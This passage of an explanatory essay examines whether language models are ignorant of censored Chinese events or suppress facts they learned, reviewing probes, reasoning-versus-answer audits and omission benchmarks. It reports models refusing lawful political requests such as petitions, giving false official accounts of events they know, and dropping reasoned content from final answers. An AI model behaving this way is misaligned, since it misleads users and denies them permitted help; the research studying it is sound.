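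At least one refusal clearly didn't come from a gap in the training data. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about Mutianyu, a popular section of the Great Wall, even though the web has plenty of text about visiting the wall. It may have declined because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

### Other languages and earlier versions

If a model gives the right answer in one language but not in another, it must have learned the answer. ChatGPT, for example, told Ahmed and colleagues about the use of force at Tiananmen only in traditional characters. But the failure in the other language doesn't prove suppression, because the fact may be rare in that language's text. In the Persian experiment by Oji and colleagues, the model often failed to recall in Persian what it had learned in English, though nobody had trained it to hide anything.

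A more direct test is to compare the model with its version from before post-training, the stage that usually produces refusals. Some developers release this earlier version. If it can correctly continue a text about an event that the finished model won't discuss, post-training is the likely cause. If neither version can produce the facts, a gap in the training data becomes more likely, although the developer's own filtering may have caused it.

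Retraining the finished model is less informative. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes retraining DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on factual answers to questions it had refused. The retrained versions refused less and could still reason well. But a model trained on the right answers can repeat them even if it had not already learned them.

Researchers also need to know whether a refusal comes from the model itself or from a filter that a company has put in front of it. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, showed that R1 censors its answers even when people run it on their own computers, where DeepSeek's filters can't affect it. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, leaving out any that three American models flagged as unsafe. The exclusion mattered because an existing collection of prompts about China contained many dangerous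 requests, and one of the American models refused 83% of it.

Only 2.7% of R1's censored replies were explicit refusals. The rest were stock statements favourable to China, such as the claim that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times. In both cases, R1 skipped the reasoning it normally writes before answering. Post-training on particular subjects would explain this, but a gap in the model's knowledge would not, because a model that lacks a fact can still write out its reasoning and guess.

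### Reasoning that never reaches the answer

When a model does write out its reasoning, researchers can compare the reasoning with the answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* made this comparison for R1 using 646 topics from China Digital Times, the archive of censored articles. In February and March 2025, the researchers asked the model in Chinese to comment on each topic as a social issue in China. They also asked about 20 subjects unrelated to China, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

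Twelve topics produced neither reasoning nor an answer. For four of these, DeepSeek's service returned the error "Content Exists Risk", and for the other eight it returned nothing. For another 72 topics, about 11% of the total, keywords from the question appeared in the reasoning but none appeared in the answer. Neither problem occurred with the 20 comparison subjects. Answers omitted the keywords more often for questions about particular events than for questions about general themes.

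This shows that R1 often starts on a subject and then changes it, but not that R1 had learned the facts, because the keywords came from the question. If somebody asked about the ring road blockade, the reasoning might begin with a statement that the user wants to discuss the ring road blockade and that this is sensitive. That statement would contain every keyword without any information about what happened. A stronger test would be to check the reasoning for facts that the question hadn't supplied, such as the unpaid wages.

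In the audit, another DeepSeek model also read R1's reasoning and wrote the answer that the reasoning seemed to call for. R1's own answers left out words such as "transparency", "policy" and "fact" more often than these did. On historical subjects, the two answers were always fairly similar, even though R1 had censored about a quarter of those topics. The authors suggest that the other model may also filter its answers, that the training data may be biased, or both. Comparing reasoning with answers can't detect a gap that affects both equally.

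### Measuring a model's internal activity

A language model turns each question into long lists of numbers as it works towards an answer. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to read information from those numbers. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) used probes on nine models from five developers, and the probes distinguished 24 questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and Tibet from 24 similar questions about other subjects without a mistake.

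The probes were also right every time when Frank trained them to tell food from technology, or even to reproduce labels assigned at random. With thousands of numbers per question and only 48 questions, a probe can always find a way to sort the questions. Frank therefore trained probes on five sensitive subjects and tested them on a sixth. At the best point in each model, accuracy averaged between 94% and 100%, so the models represent political sensitivity in general. But a small Microsoft model scored 99%, and a model could easily recognize that a question about police and striking workers is sensitive without having learned anything about the strike.

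Changing the activity is more informative. When Frank interfered with the part associated with political sensitivity, three of four models gave accurate answers, which they couldn't have done without knowing the facts. The fourth described the wrong events or otherwise made things up in 72% of its answers. Frank attributes this to the model storing the facts together with the tendency to censor them, so that the intervention damaged both. The model may also have learned the facts poorly.

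Other methods search for unusual activity without researchers choosing a subject in advance. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a second model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then ranked subjects by how much the two still differed. With Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, politically sensitive subjects ranked far higher than expected by chance. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern of activity related to Chinese government positions in a newer Qwen model and in DeepSeek-R1. Either result could reflect the pretraining text as well as later training by the developers.

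The clearest evidence of hidden knowledge comes from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026), which found that censored Chinese models often contain facts that their answers contradict. For example, a Qwen3 model that usually gives a false account of how the Chinese government treats Uyghurs occasionally gives an accurate one, with details it could not have gotten right by luck.

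We can't tell from their result how often false answers come from suppression, because they preferred questions that the model sometimes answered truthfully. That would leave out most of the questions it couldn't answer at all. A true answer proves that the model learned the fact, but the model could also have learned a fact and still give a long run of false answers about it.

### Requests that need little knowledge

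Some refusals can't come from ignorance because the request requires hardly any facts. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board asked ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. According to *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III but not against the king of Thailand.

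The Board couldn't determine why the models refused. The models' own explanations didn't help, since some cited a policy against criticizing named leaders and then criticized Trump when asked. One Google model replied that it couldn't violate Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which forbid insulting the monarchy, but Thai law didn't apply because the Board had asked in English through an Australian internet connection. Pretraining might contribute to a refusal like that by teaching the model about the law, rather than by leaving something out.

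Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, changed only the place. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organizing a petition, and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy or in a fictional location. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models refused in English:

| Models built in | Request set in China | In a foreign democracy | In a fictional place |
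|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| United States | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

If ignorance caused these refusals, the models should have refused most often for the fictional places, which they can't know anything about. Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but pointed people in Chinese cities towards official channels. American models were also more cautious about China, but much less so.

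Like the censors King and colleagues had studied on Chinese social media, the Chinese models blocked organizing more than opinion. They refused 59.7% of requests to organize people and 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half the time even when the proposed gathering supported the government. But they were less tolerant of criticism than the censors of 2011 appeared to be, refusing 42% of requests that criticized the government without organizing anyone. The models weren't mistaking criticism for organizing. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead, the three that never refused this task recognized 95% of the criticism as not mobilizing anyone.

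These models would therefore probably refuse to help a worker in the factory town with a petition about unpaid wages, whether or not they had read about the factory.

Researchers can also put the fact in the request. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, asked models current in July 2026 to write social media posts based on English statements they supplied. Fifty were uncontroversial, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. Another 50 were factual but critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. The table shows how often some of the models wrote a post that kept the claim intact:

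| Model | Uncontroversial statements | Statements critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

Some of Kimi K3's drop came from Moonshot's filter, which blocked 55 of the 200 requests about China. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, hardly changed its behaviour, so a model's country of origin doesn't determine how it will respond.

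The biology models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data did well when the prompt contained the information they lacked. A model that is only ignorant should do the same. Somebody who got no answer about the ring road could therefore paste in a resident's post and ask for a summary. If the model summarized it readily, its earlier claim to have no information was probably true. If it refused, that would show that it was unwilling to discuss the subject, but not whether it had learned about the blockade.

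### From refusing to reframing

Newer Chinese models seem to refuse less and give the government's version more. For *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text. Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the share of answers that favoured the official account rose from 4.8% to 33.0%, while refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%. The models differed somewhat in size and design, which might explain part of the change. Frank found a similar shift in one family of text models. Refusals fell from 25% to zero over three generations as official framing increased.

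A reframed answer might describe the tanks near Tiananmen Square as a military parade, or a detention camp in Xinjiang as a vocational training centre. Software that searched for typical refusal phrases caught 73% of the explicit refusals but only 4.6% of the reframed answers. Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models deflected political requests without openly refusing in 23% of their Chinese answers and 2% of their English ones. An audit that counts only refusal phrases, especially in English, will miss many of these evasive answers.

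Reframing also makes ignorance harder to rule out. A model might call a row of tanks a parade because it didn't recognize the photograph. Yang and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. When they reduced famous images to black silhouettes, models still used official framing in 9 of 54 answers about a photograph of the 1989 hunger strike. The models never used it for silhouettes of a cat, a child and a formal portrait, so they apparently reframed the image when they recognized its subject.

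But a model can recognize a subject without knowing any account of it that differs from the official one. The models from Mistral and Meta in the same study gave official framing in 1.6% of their English answers and 6.4% of their Chinese ones, while the Chinese models went from 7.1% to 18.7%. The odds rose at least as steeply for the Western models, whose developers had no obvious reason to favour Beijing in Chinese, so Chinese training text probably contributes to the increase. Either planted news or the deletion of other accounts could have this effect. If a model says that mediation settled the dispute at the shoe factory, it may be withholding what it learned about the police, or its training text may have contained no other explanation.

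### Famous events and local ones

These studies support an argument that deletion hardly matters for language models. Chinese platforms have deleted posts about Tiananmen for decades, yet Chinese models have learned what happened. Foreign books, newspapers and encyclopedias supplied the facts, which developers then had to suppress. Frank makes the claim broadly, writing that models "do not lack the knowledge that alignment constrains." If that is right, someone who wants Chinese models to be more informative should focus on changing post-training rather than the corpus.

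The argument is persuasive for famous events, but the way researchers choose their questions makes it almost impossible for these studies to find a gap in a model's knowledge. Researchers need to know the right answer before they can mark one wrong. Frank used six subjects covered by newspapers around the world, including Hong Kong and COVID-19. Casademunt and colleagues used 12 well-known subjects and took the correct facts from an American model's answers, keeping only those that appeared in at least three of 20 attempts. A fact that had disappeared from the web could not have made the list. Even the more obscure dissidents in Pan and Xu's study had attracted the attention of Human Rights Watch or Wikipedia's editors.

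Foreign text helps much less with subjects little known abroad, as the Persian experiment showed. If nobody abroad wrote about a local strike, residents' posts may be the only source. If those are deleted before training, the model doesn't learn about the strike, so the developer has nothing to suppress.

American models could help to measure this, because their developers have little reason to hide a strike in a Chinese town. Pan and Xu found that these models almost never refused but were completely wrong in 6% to 10% of their responses. It would be useful to know whether those errors were concentrated among the least famous people and events, as we would expect if gaps in the training text caused them. Some of these errors would occur even without deletion, since models also make mistakes about obscure people in countries that delete nothing.

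The 646 topics from China Digital Times include 92 specific incidents and disasters, probably the closest any of these studies comes to covering local events. Researchers could choose the smaller ones, check which had foreign coverage, and ask American and Chinese models for details that can't be guessed from the question. They could then compare the answers with those about equally small incidents from local newspapers in a country with little censorship. If deletion causes ignorance, the American models should do worse on the Chinese incidents, especially those without foreign coverage. This test would still underestimate how much ignorance deletion causes, because crawlers can copy the archived articles.

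## Can a model notice what its training data lacks?

A model given both a complete poem and a copy with lines missing can now find nearly all the missing lines. Many models also decline to answer questions about names they don't recognize. But nobody seems to have shown that a model can tell when somebody has removed a subject from its training data, except where other people have written about the removal.

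A model could be able to notice one kind of missing information but not others. If it is given a local paper's original report on a ring road protest and a later version without the paragraph about the police, it can find the omission by comparing the two. If someone asks who owned the town's shoe factory, the model needs some way to tell whether it ever learned the owner's name. To work out that censors had removed most of what the town's residents wrote, it would need to know roughly how much they wrote, which it can't learn from the corpus alone.

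### Finding missing lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the easiest case, giving each of 14 models both an original and a shortened version and asking it to list exactly what was missing. The shortened versions lacked about a tenth of the lines in a poem, of the numbers in a sequence, or of the changed lines in a proposed code edit. The poetry prompt explained that a student was reciting the poem from memory and wanted to know which lines they had skipped.

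The score, called F1, falls when a model overlooks missing items or lists items that aren't missing. If eight lines are missing and a model lists ten, six of them correctly, its F1 score is 67%.

The best of the 14 models averaged 71%. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and the leaderboard on AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* page still had no newer ones at the top in June 2026. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which reran the benchmark to try out a format for describing AI tests, got much higher scores on two of the three tasks from a somewhat newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet:

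| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7% | 29.5% | 23.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, 2026 rerun | 98.6% | 100% | 23.4% or 44.7% |

The two scores for code come from two different prompts. With either prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet found more than 90% of the missing lines, but it listed 13 or 26 lines per example, depending on the prompt, when fewer than four were missing on average.

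In the first full run, the combined score for all three tasks was 71% with one prompt and 59% with the other. The researchers then split the work into batches of 80 examples, checked for missing answers and reran the batches that had gone wrong, which raised the scores to 96% and 92%. Claude 4 Sonnet is well behind today's best models, which probably do better. A model that can run code could solve every task with a short program that compares the texts, without reading them closely.

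The older models' mistakes were specific to omissions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, three of the models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, at least in poems and number sequences. When many lines are missing, several of them are often consecutive, and the researchers think a model can then copy the whole run from the original until it reaches a line that the shortened version still has. A model may therefore find it harder to notice that one sentence about the police is missing from a long report than that the second half is missing.

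Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deletions because of attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on relevant information elsewhere in a text. Attention can pick out an inserted line because the line consists of tokens, but a deleted line leaves no tokens to pick out. To test this, they marked each deletion with a placeholder reading "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67% to 83%, GPT-4.1-mini's from 36% to 52%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40% to 62%. A row of underscores also helped, though less.

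This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A placeholder also shows the number and location of the omissions, which would make the task easier regardless of why it was hard.

Censorship sometimes leaves placeholders too, such as the removal notices on Chinese blogs and forums. But these notices look much the same from page to page, so a developer who removes near-identical pages from a corpus would probably discard most of them.

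### Omissions in clinical notes

Finding missing lines is much easier than noticing deletion from training data, because a model has no uncensored version of its corpus to compare against. Checking medical notes is a somewhat more realistic test. AI programs called scribes listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes, and a second model can check each draft against the transcript. The second model has to compare their meanings, because a good note doesn't repeat the transcript word for word.

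In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct note and a copy containing one error. They removed a fact from 298 of the copies and added or altered one in the other 202. They then tried eight ways of asking a model to check the notes, and measured how often it rated the flawed copy below the correct one. Guessing would score 50%. The eight methods scored between 79% and 94% for added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% for omissions.

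The best version ranked 69% of pairs correctly when no trace of the deleted fact survived, and 53% when the note still mentioned it somewhere else. Some of that difference is reasonable, since a note that mentions an allergy once instead of twice hasn't lost much. But a doctor may look for the allergy only under the heading where it belongs, and so miss it.

Rewording the instructions, asking eight times and letting software optimize the prompt all failed to produce a useful detector. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped, because it gave the model something specific to look for, such as a penicillin allergy, which an open question like "Is anything missing?" does not. One version of this method caught 25% of the notes with omissions and falsely flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. Another caught 37% and falsely flagged 6.2%.

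These figures probably understate what models can do. To keep costs realistic, Fox and colleagues ran their eight basic versions without letting the model reason first. They also tried two of the versions on another developer's model, whose reasoning could not be switched off. One version caught about a fifth of the omissions with few false alarms, but the gap between omissions and other errors remained. Doctors may not have this weakness. In an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients, which Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught between a quarter and a third of both omissions and other errors.

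In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when models reviewed answer keys meant to list every acceptable answer to a question. The models noticed wrongly added answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. By a stricter measure, the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 30 percentage points for additions and 9 for omissions. A reviewer can check each answer on the list, but has to think of a missing answer before noticing that it isn't there.

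For a news report, other reports can take the place of the transcript. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that collects similar articles from the three days before a story appeared. A language model compares passages from the story and those articles, then suggests what the story left out and why, for example to play down a political motive. Adding these suggestions to existing false-news detectors improved their accuracy by about five percentage points on average.

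If one newspaper had reported the police operation in the factory town and another hadn't, this method could reveal the difference. But if deletion had left only fifty copies of the story about mediation, all the articles would agree, so comparing them would not reveal that anything was missing.

### Recognizing a name

People usually ask a model questions without giving it anything to compare, so it helps if the model can detect whether it has learned anything about the subject.

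Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of this inside two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate signals, only a few of which are active at any moment. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

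For all four kinds of subject, some signals were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One signal for unknown names was active on the made-up player Wilson Brown, the film title "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

The signals also affect what a model does. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names, and it declined to answer some of them. When they strengthened the signal for unknown names, it declined nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the signal for known names, it made up an answer about Wilson Brown. They had found the signals in the version from before post-training, so post-training probably gave an existing signal a new use. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in one of Meta's Llama models.

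A further test used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The signal for unknown names was active more often on these songs, and the signal for known names less often. So a model can register, at least to some extent, that its training data had no text about a subject, whether because the subject didn't exist yet or because censors removed every mention of it.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, seems to work in much the same way. The signals that make it reply that it can't answer are on by default when a user asks a question, and a familiar name turns them off. It answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but that it had no definitive record of an athlete called Michael Batkin. When researchers activated the signals for a known answer, it named an apparently random sport for Batkin, such as chess.

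This mechanism can fail if a name is familiar but the answer isn't. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the signals for a known answer, and when the researchers suppressed those signals strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. The researchers often had to change signals by much more than the signals normally vary, so the signals probably explain only part of the behaviour.

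### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the way developers train models would lead them to make false statements even if the training data contained no errors. For example, when asked for a date and told to answer only if it knew, one model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Birthdays show why this happens. A person's birthday can't be inferred from other facts about them, so if the corpus doesn't mention it, the best a model can do in pretraining is to give each of the 365 days about the same probability. Those probabilities are well calibrated, but if the model has to write a date, it will be wrong about 364 times out of 365. Pretraining does little to teach it to write "I don't know" instead, because people who write "She was born on" nearly always continue with a date.

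The same applies to facts that a corpus mentions too rarely for the model to learn, and most large corpora contain many of these. Suppose a corpus mentions strikes 1,000 times, and 200 of the strikes appear only once. A statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing estimates that about 20% of further mentions from the same source would concern strikes that the corpus doesn't contain. A large share of single mentions therefore suggests that many other facts are missing. But the rule only covers text from the same source, so if censors delete every post about strikes that involve the police, the estimate leaves out those strikes too.

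In practice, models can be confidently wrong about subjects their training data lacks. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) tested a model on people it had never read about. During training, the model became overconfident in wrong answers instead of spreading its probabilities over the possible ones. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that models fabricate more about subjects that are rarer in their training data. It also found that models treat concepts that don't exist much like rare ones. A model might therefore respond to a protest that censors had nearly erased much as it would to an invented one.

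Common facts can also displace rare ones that a model did train on. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) found that when two pieces of knowledge share much of their wording, a model tends to answer falsely with the more frequent one. For example, if ninety documents describe disputes at shoe factories that ended in mediation and one describes a dispute that ended with the police, most of the words in a question about the police case will be associated with mediation, so the model may give that as the outcome.

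It's less clear that models prefer famous names. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that in 40% to 70% of wrong answers, the model named something more popular than the correct answer. But even if popularity made no difference, the wrong answer would be the more popular of the two about half the time, and more often when the correct answer is obscure.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found the opposite pattern when models had to choose between two scientists. One Claude model chose wrongly in 17% of cases when the wrong scientist was the more famous, and in 34% of the other cases. The paper attributes the errors instead to specific associations, such as a strong link between a scientist and a particular university or prize. If that is right, a model's guess about the factory town will depend more on what else it has learned about that town than on which towns are famous.

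### A familiar town with a missing protest

These findings suggest that partial deletion misleads a model more than complete deletion. Suppose censors removed all 300 posts about a protest in a town, but the corpus still contains 2,000 documents that mention the town, covering its bus timetables, shoe factory and lantern festival. A nearby village appears nowhere in the corpus. The model would probably be more misled about the town than about the village.

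If someone asks about a protest in the village, the model should keep to its default answer of "I don't know" because the village's name is unfamiliar. If they ask about the protest in the town, the town's familiar name would tend to switch that default off, even though the model has learned nothing about the protest. The model might make up a date when asked when the blockade began, or confidently deny that there was a blockade when asked whether one happened. A censor who removes only text about the protest leaves all the other text that makes the town familiar, and official stories about the town would make it more familiar.

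This is an inference that nobody seems to have tested directly. The Karpathy answer is one example of the right kind, but nobody had deleted anything. Ferrando and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle it either. It left out names about which the model got exactly one fact right, and it would have classed the town as known once the model got two facts right, however much else was missing.

There is also some evidence against the inference. Besides the signals for names, Ferrando and colleagues found signals that seem to represent uncertainty and that predict wrong answers. A model might use these to recognize that it knows the town but not the protest. Researchers traced the signals described here in models from 2024, and newer models may better distinguish knowing a name from knowing a particular fact.

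Researchers could test this inference by inventing towns, leaving some out of the training text and including everything about the others except one event. If the inference is right, a model should produce made-up accounts or denials of the event more often for the towns in its training text. The Persian experiment by Oji and colleagues came fairly close to this test, because one of its filters removed particular facts but left other text about the same people. However, the models had to choose one of five answers, and "I don't know" was not an option.

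Even if a model notices that it lacks something, it may not tell the user. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) studied questions that leave out a detail needed to answer them. Models sometimes recognized the problem in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. The detail was missing from the question, not from the training data, but an answer about the town could go wrong in the same way.

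### Silences that people have written about

A model can learn that platforms censor a subject if its training data includes text describing the censorship. A model trained only on the surviving WeChat articles in Ng's study would learn that people seldom write "six-four", the shorthand for the Tiananmen crackdown. If its corpus also included Ng's report, the model could learn that a filter was probably the reason.

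When a model says that Chinese platforms censor references to Tiananmen, it is therefore probably repeating what journalists and researchers have written. The answer is useful, but it doesn't show that the model detected a gap in its own training data. The censorship of Tiananmen is among the best documented in the world, while no one may have written that posts about the shoe factory had disappeared.

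General knowledge about censorship can still help a model when no text documents a particular silence. In the earlier example with 1,000 towns, a model that has learned that platforms delete posts about protests should raise its estimate of the chance that a silent town had a protest from 0.6% towards 9.5%. But the estimate rises equally for every silent town in the country, so the model can't tell which of them had a protest.

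To show that a model can detect deletion, researchers would have to show that it can distinguish a subject that somebody removed from one that never existed. They could invent 200 protests and write documents about 100 of them, then delete those documents before training but leave in the stray replies and traffic notices that a real censor might miss. They would write nothing about the other 100. If the model suspected deletion equally often in both groups, it would only be reacting to unfamiliar names or to the general subject of protests. Nobody seems to have published an experiment like this, or one that compares a model's account of what its corpus omits with a known list of deletions.

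Developers know what a model lacks if they train it only on text from before a certain date, but such a model may be a poor test of whether models can notice censorship. If its text ended in 1930, the model could perhaps work out that it had nothing from later years, since every subject would stop at about the same time. Censorship rarely leaves such a clear boundary. When censors remove reports of a protest, the model still has text about the town from before and after the protest, and about other towns from the same days.

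Deletion may leave a smaller trace, though. Suppose the town's forum normally gets 40 posts a day, and the corpus contains none from the three days of the blockade. Anyone with access to the corpus could count the posts by date and see that something had interrupted them, although a broken server would leave the same gap. Unless a model can search the corpus when it answers a question, it has only what training left in its weights, and training never rewarded it for counting each day's posts.

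## Can a model be taught to flag gaps in its training data?

A developer who knows which subject is missing from a model's training data can teach the model to decline questions about it. But state deletion usually leaves gaps that the developer doesn't know about, and nobody seems to have taught a model to flag those. A model would need outside evidence of what censors removed. Several methods could supply some of that evidence, but they work best for events that people elsewhere have already noticed.

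### Medicine removed in three ways

The closest experiment concerns medicine, not politics. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages. They wanted to know how a developer could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, and used medicine as a harmless stand-in. Classifiers marked the medical text, and the researchers then kept it from the models in three ways:

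- They dropped every document that the classifier labelled medical, about 18% of the total.
- They replaced each medical token with a placeholder, a special token meaning "hidden", and kept the rest of the document.
- They left the medical tokens in place but didn't train the model to predict them, so it read them only as context for other words.

Dropping whole documents removed too much non-medical text and left some medical text in. About half of the tokens in the dropped documents weren't medical. Only 23% of all the documents had no medical tokens, so most of the remaining documents still contained a few.

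On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. The model trained with whole documents removed matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power, so it had learned far more medicine.

The researchers also asked the largest models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. According to the paper's main text, filtering individual tokens made answers 10 times less correct and 4 times less relevant and coherent, but a figure caption gives "up to" 20 times and 3 times. The loss is large by either set of figures, and dropping documents did less damage.

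When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with medical words only as context listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The model trained without medical documents correctly mentioned contaminated food but named the wrong bacteria. The paper prints answers to five randomly chosen questions, and none of the filtered models' answers included a statement like "I don't know."

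### Recognizing a subject without having learned it

The filtered models could still recognize medical text. Rathi and Radford used probes on each model's internal activity to label every token as medical or not. The probes did nearly as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered one, and the difference shrank as the models grew. But in models with 61 million weights that were filtered token by token, the probes were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. They did better on models filtered by whole document, which had presumably learned more of the medical vocabulary.

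The researchers then trained the largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, and tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with placeholders refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with medical words only as context refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

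Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal training mainly requires a model to distinguish tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. This is easy if the model has hardly ever trained on a word like "catheter", but harder if the word appeared in hundreds of sentences left after the deletion and the model partly learned it.

The bad result also depended on the form of the refusal. When it had to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, the model trained without medical documents rarely refused ordinary questions and refused medical ones only slightly less often than the unfiltered model did.

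State deletion most closely resembles dropping whole documents. Censors remove entire posts, usually without leaving a mark that reaches the corpus, and scattered mentions survive elsewhere. The experiment doesn't show that a model needs a mark to learn where its gaps are, although placeholders also helped models find missing lines in AbsenceBench. The health questions contained ordinary medical words, not placeholders, and the placeholder model had also lost much more medical content than the one trained without medical documents. To isolate the effect of the mark, researchers would have to train another model on the same text with the same tokens removed and no placeholders left behind.

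The analogy is weaker in other ways too, most of which make censorship harder to flag. Medicine has its own vocabulary, whereas a post about the ring road consists of words like "police", "wages" and "road", which appear billions of times in every model's training data. If a model detects gaps by unfamiliar words, it will find few here, perhaps only the name of the factory. The trouble with neurology and infectious disease also suggests that a model might learn to recognize questions about Chinese protests in general without being able to tell which protests its corpus lacks.

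Rathi and Radford also knew what they had removed, so they could write refusals for questions about exactly that material. A refusal doesn't reliably signal a gap in the training data, either. The unfiltered model learned to refuse some health questions too, although it could often have answered them correctly.

### Comparing languages and platforms

Somebody has to find out what a state has deleted before a developer can write training examples about it. One way is to compare a censored source with an uncensored one, as researchers did with Weibo and Twitter in 2011. Language models can now make such comparisons fact by fact.

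*WikiGap* (2025) uses a program called InfoGap to compare Wikipedia articles about the same subject in two languages. InfoGap splits each article into single facts, searches the other article for facts with a similar meaning, and has a language model check whether they match. InfoGap then lists the facts that appear in only one article. A developer could run the same procedure on mainland and Taiwanese news, and train the model to mention when the mainland reports lack something.

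InfoGap misses some omissions. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) compared InfoGap with its own labelling and found that InfoGap counts a match even if the English article contains only part of the information. If a Taiwanese report says that workers blocked the road and police cleared them, and a mainland report mentions only the blocked road, InfoGap might count them as a match.

Comparing Chinese and English articles about protests would also find many differences that have nothing to do with censorship. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) compared every pair among 20 language editions of Wikipedia and found that they agree more about science than about religion. The software that matches sentences across languages also works better for some pairs than for others, so the paper calculates a separate baseline for each pair. The protest comparison would need a similar baseline, such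 as how much Chinese and English articles normally differ about politics in a country that deletes little.

The more serious limit is that both sources may omit the same event. If no Taiwanese newspaper covered the blockade, the comparison finds no gap, and a model trained on the results would learn that nothing is missing. Classifying the surviving text doesn't help either. The program that Ahmed and colleagues trained to spot sanitized text can suggest that an article resembles official writing, but it can't identify which articles were deleted.

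### Archives of deleted posts

If researchers save posts and check them later, a developer can train a classifier on the results to distinguish posts that disappeared from posts that stayed. Ze, Hu and Prodani (2025) trained such a classifier in *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship*, using random samples from Weiboscope, an archive of Weibo posts that records which ones censors removed. They mainly wanted to see whether this was feasible.

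It estimates something close to d(x), the chance that censors delete a document of a given type, which nobody can work out from the surviving corpus alone. With a good estimate, a developer could judge how likely a protest is to leave any report, and so how much a model should conclude from the absence of reports. The developer could then train the model to flag questions on subjects where events are unlikely to leave any report.

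The labels need cleaning first, because platforms delete posts for many reasons. *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025) sorted censored posts from Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia into six types, one of which covers spam, gambling and copyright. A model trained on unsorted labels might learn from deleted gambling posts to warn users that its sources on online poker are incomplete.

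Labels also go out of date. Posts about COVID-19 were among the most deleted on Weibo in early 2020 but not at the end of that year. An archive contains only posts that appeared in public, so a subject that filters block completely, such as "six-four" on WeChat, can look uncensored.

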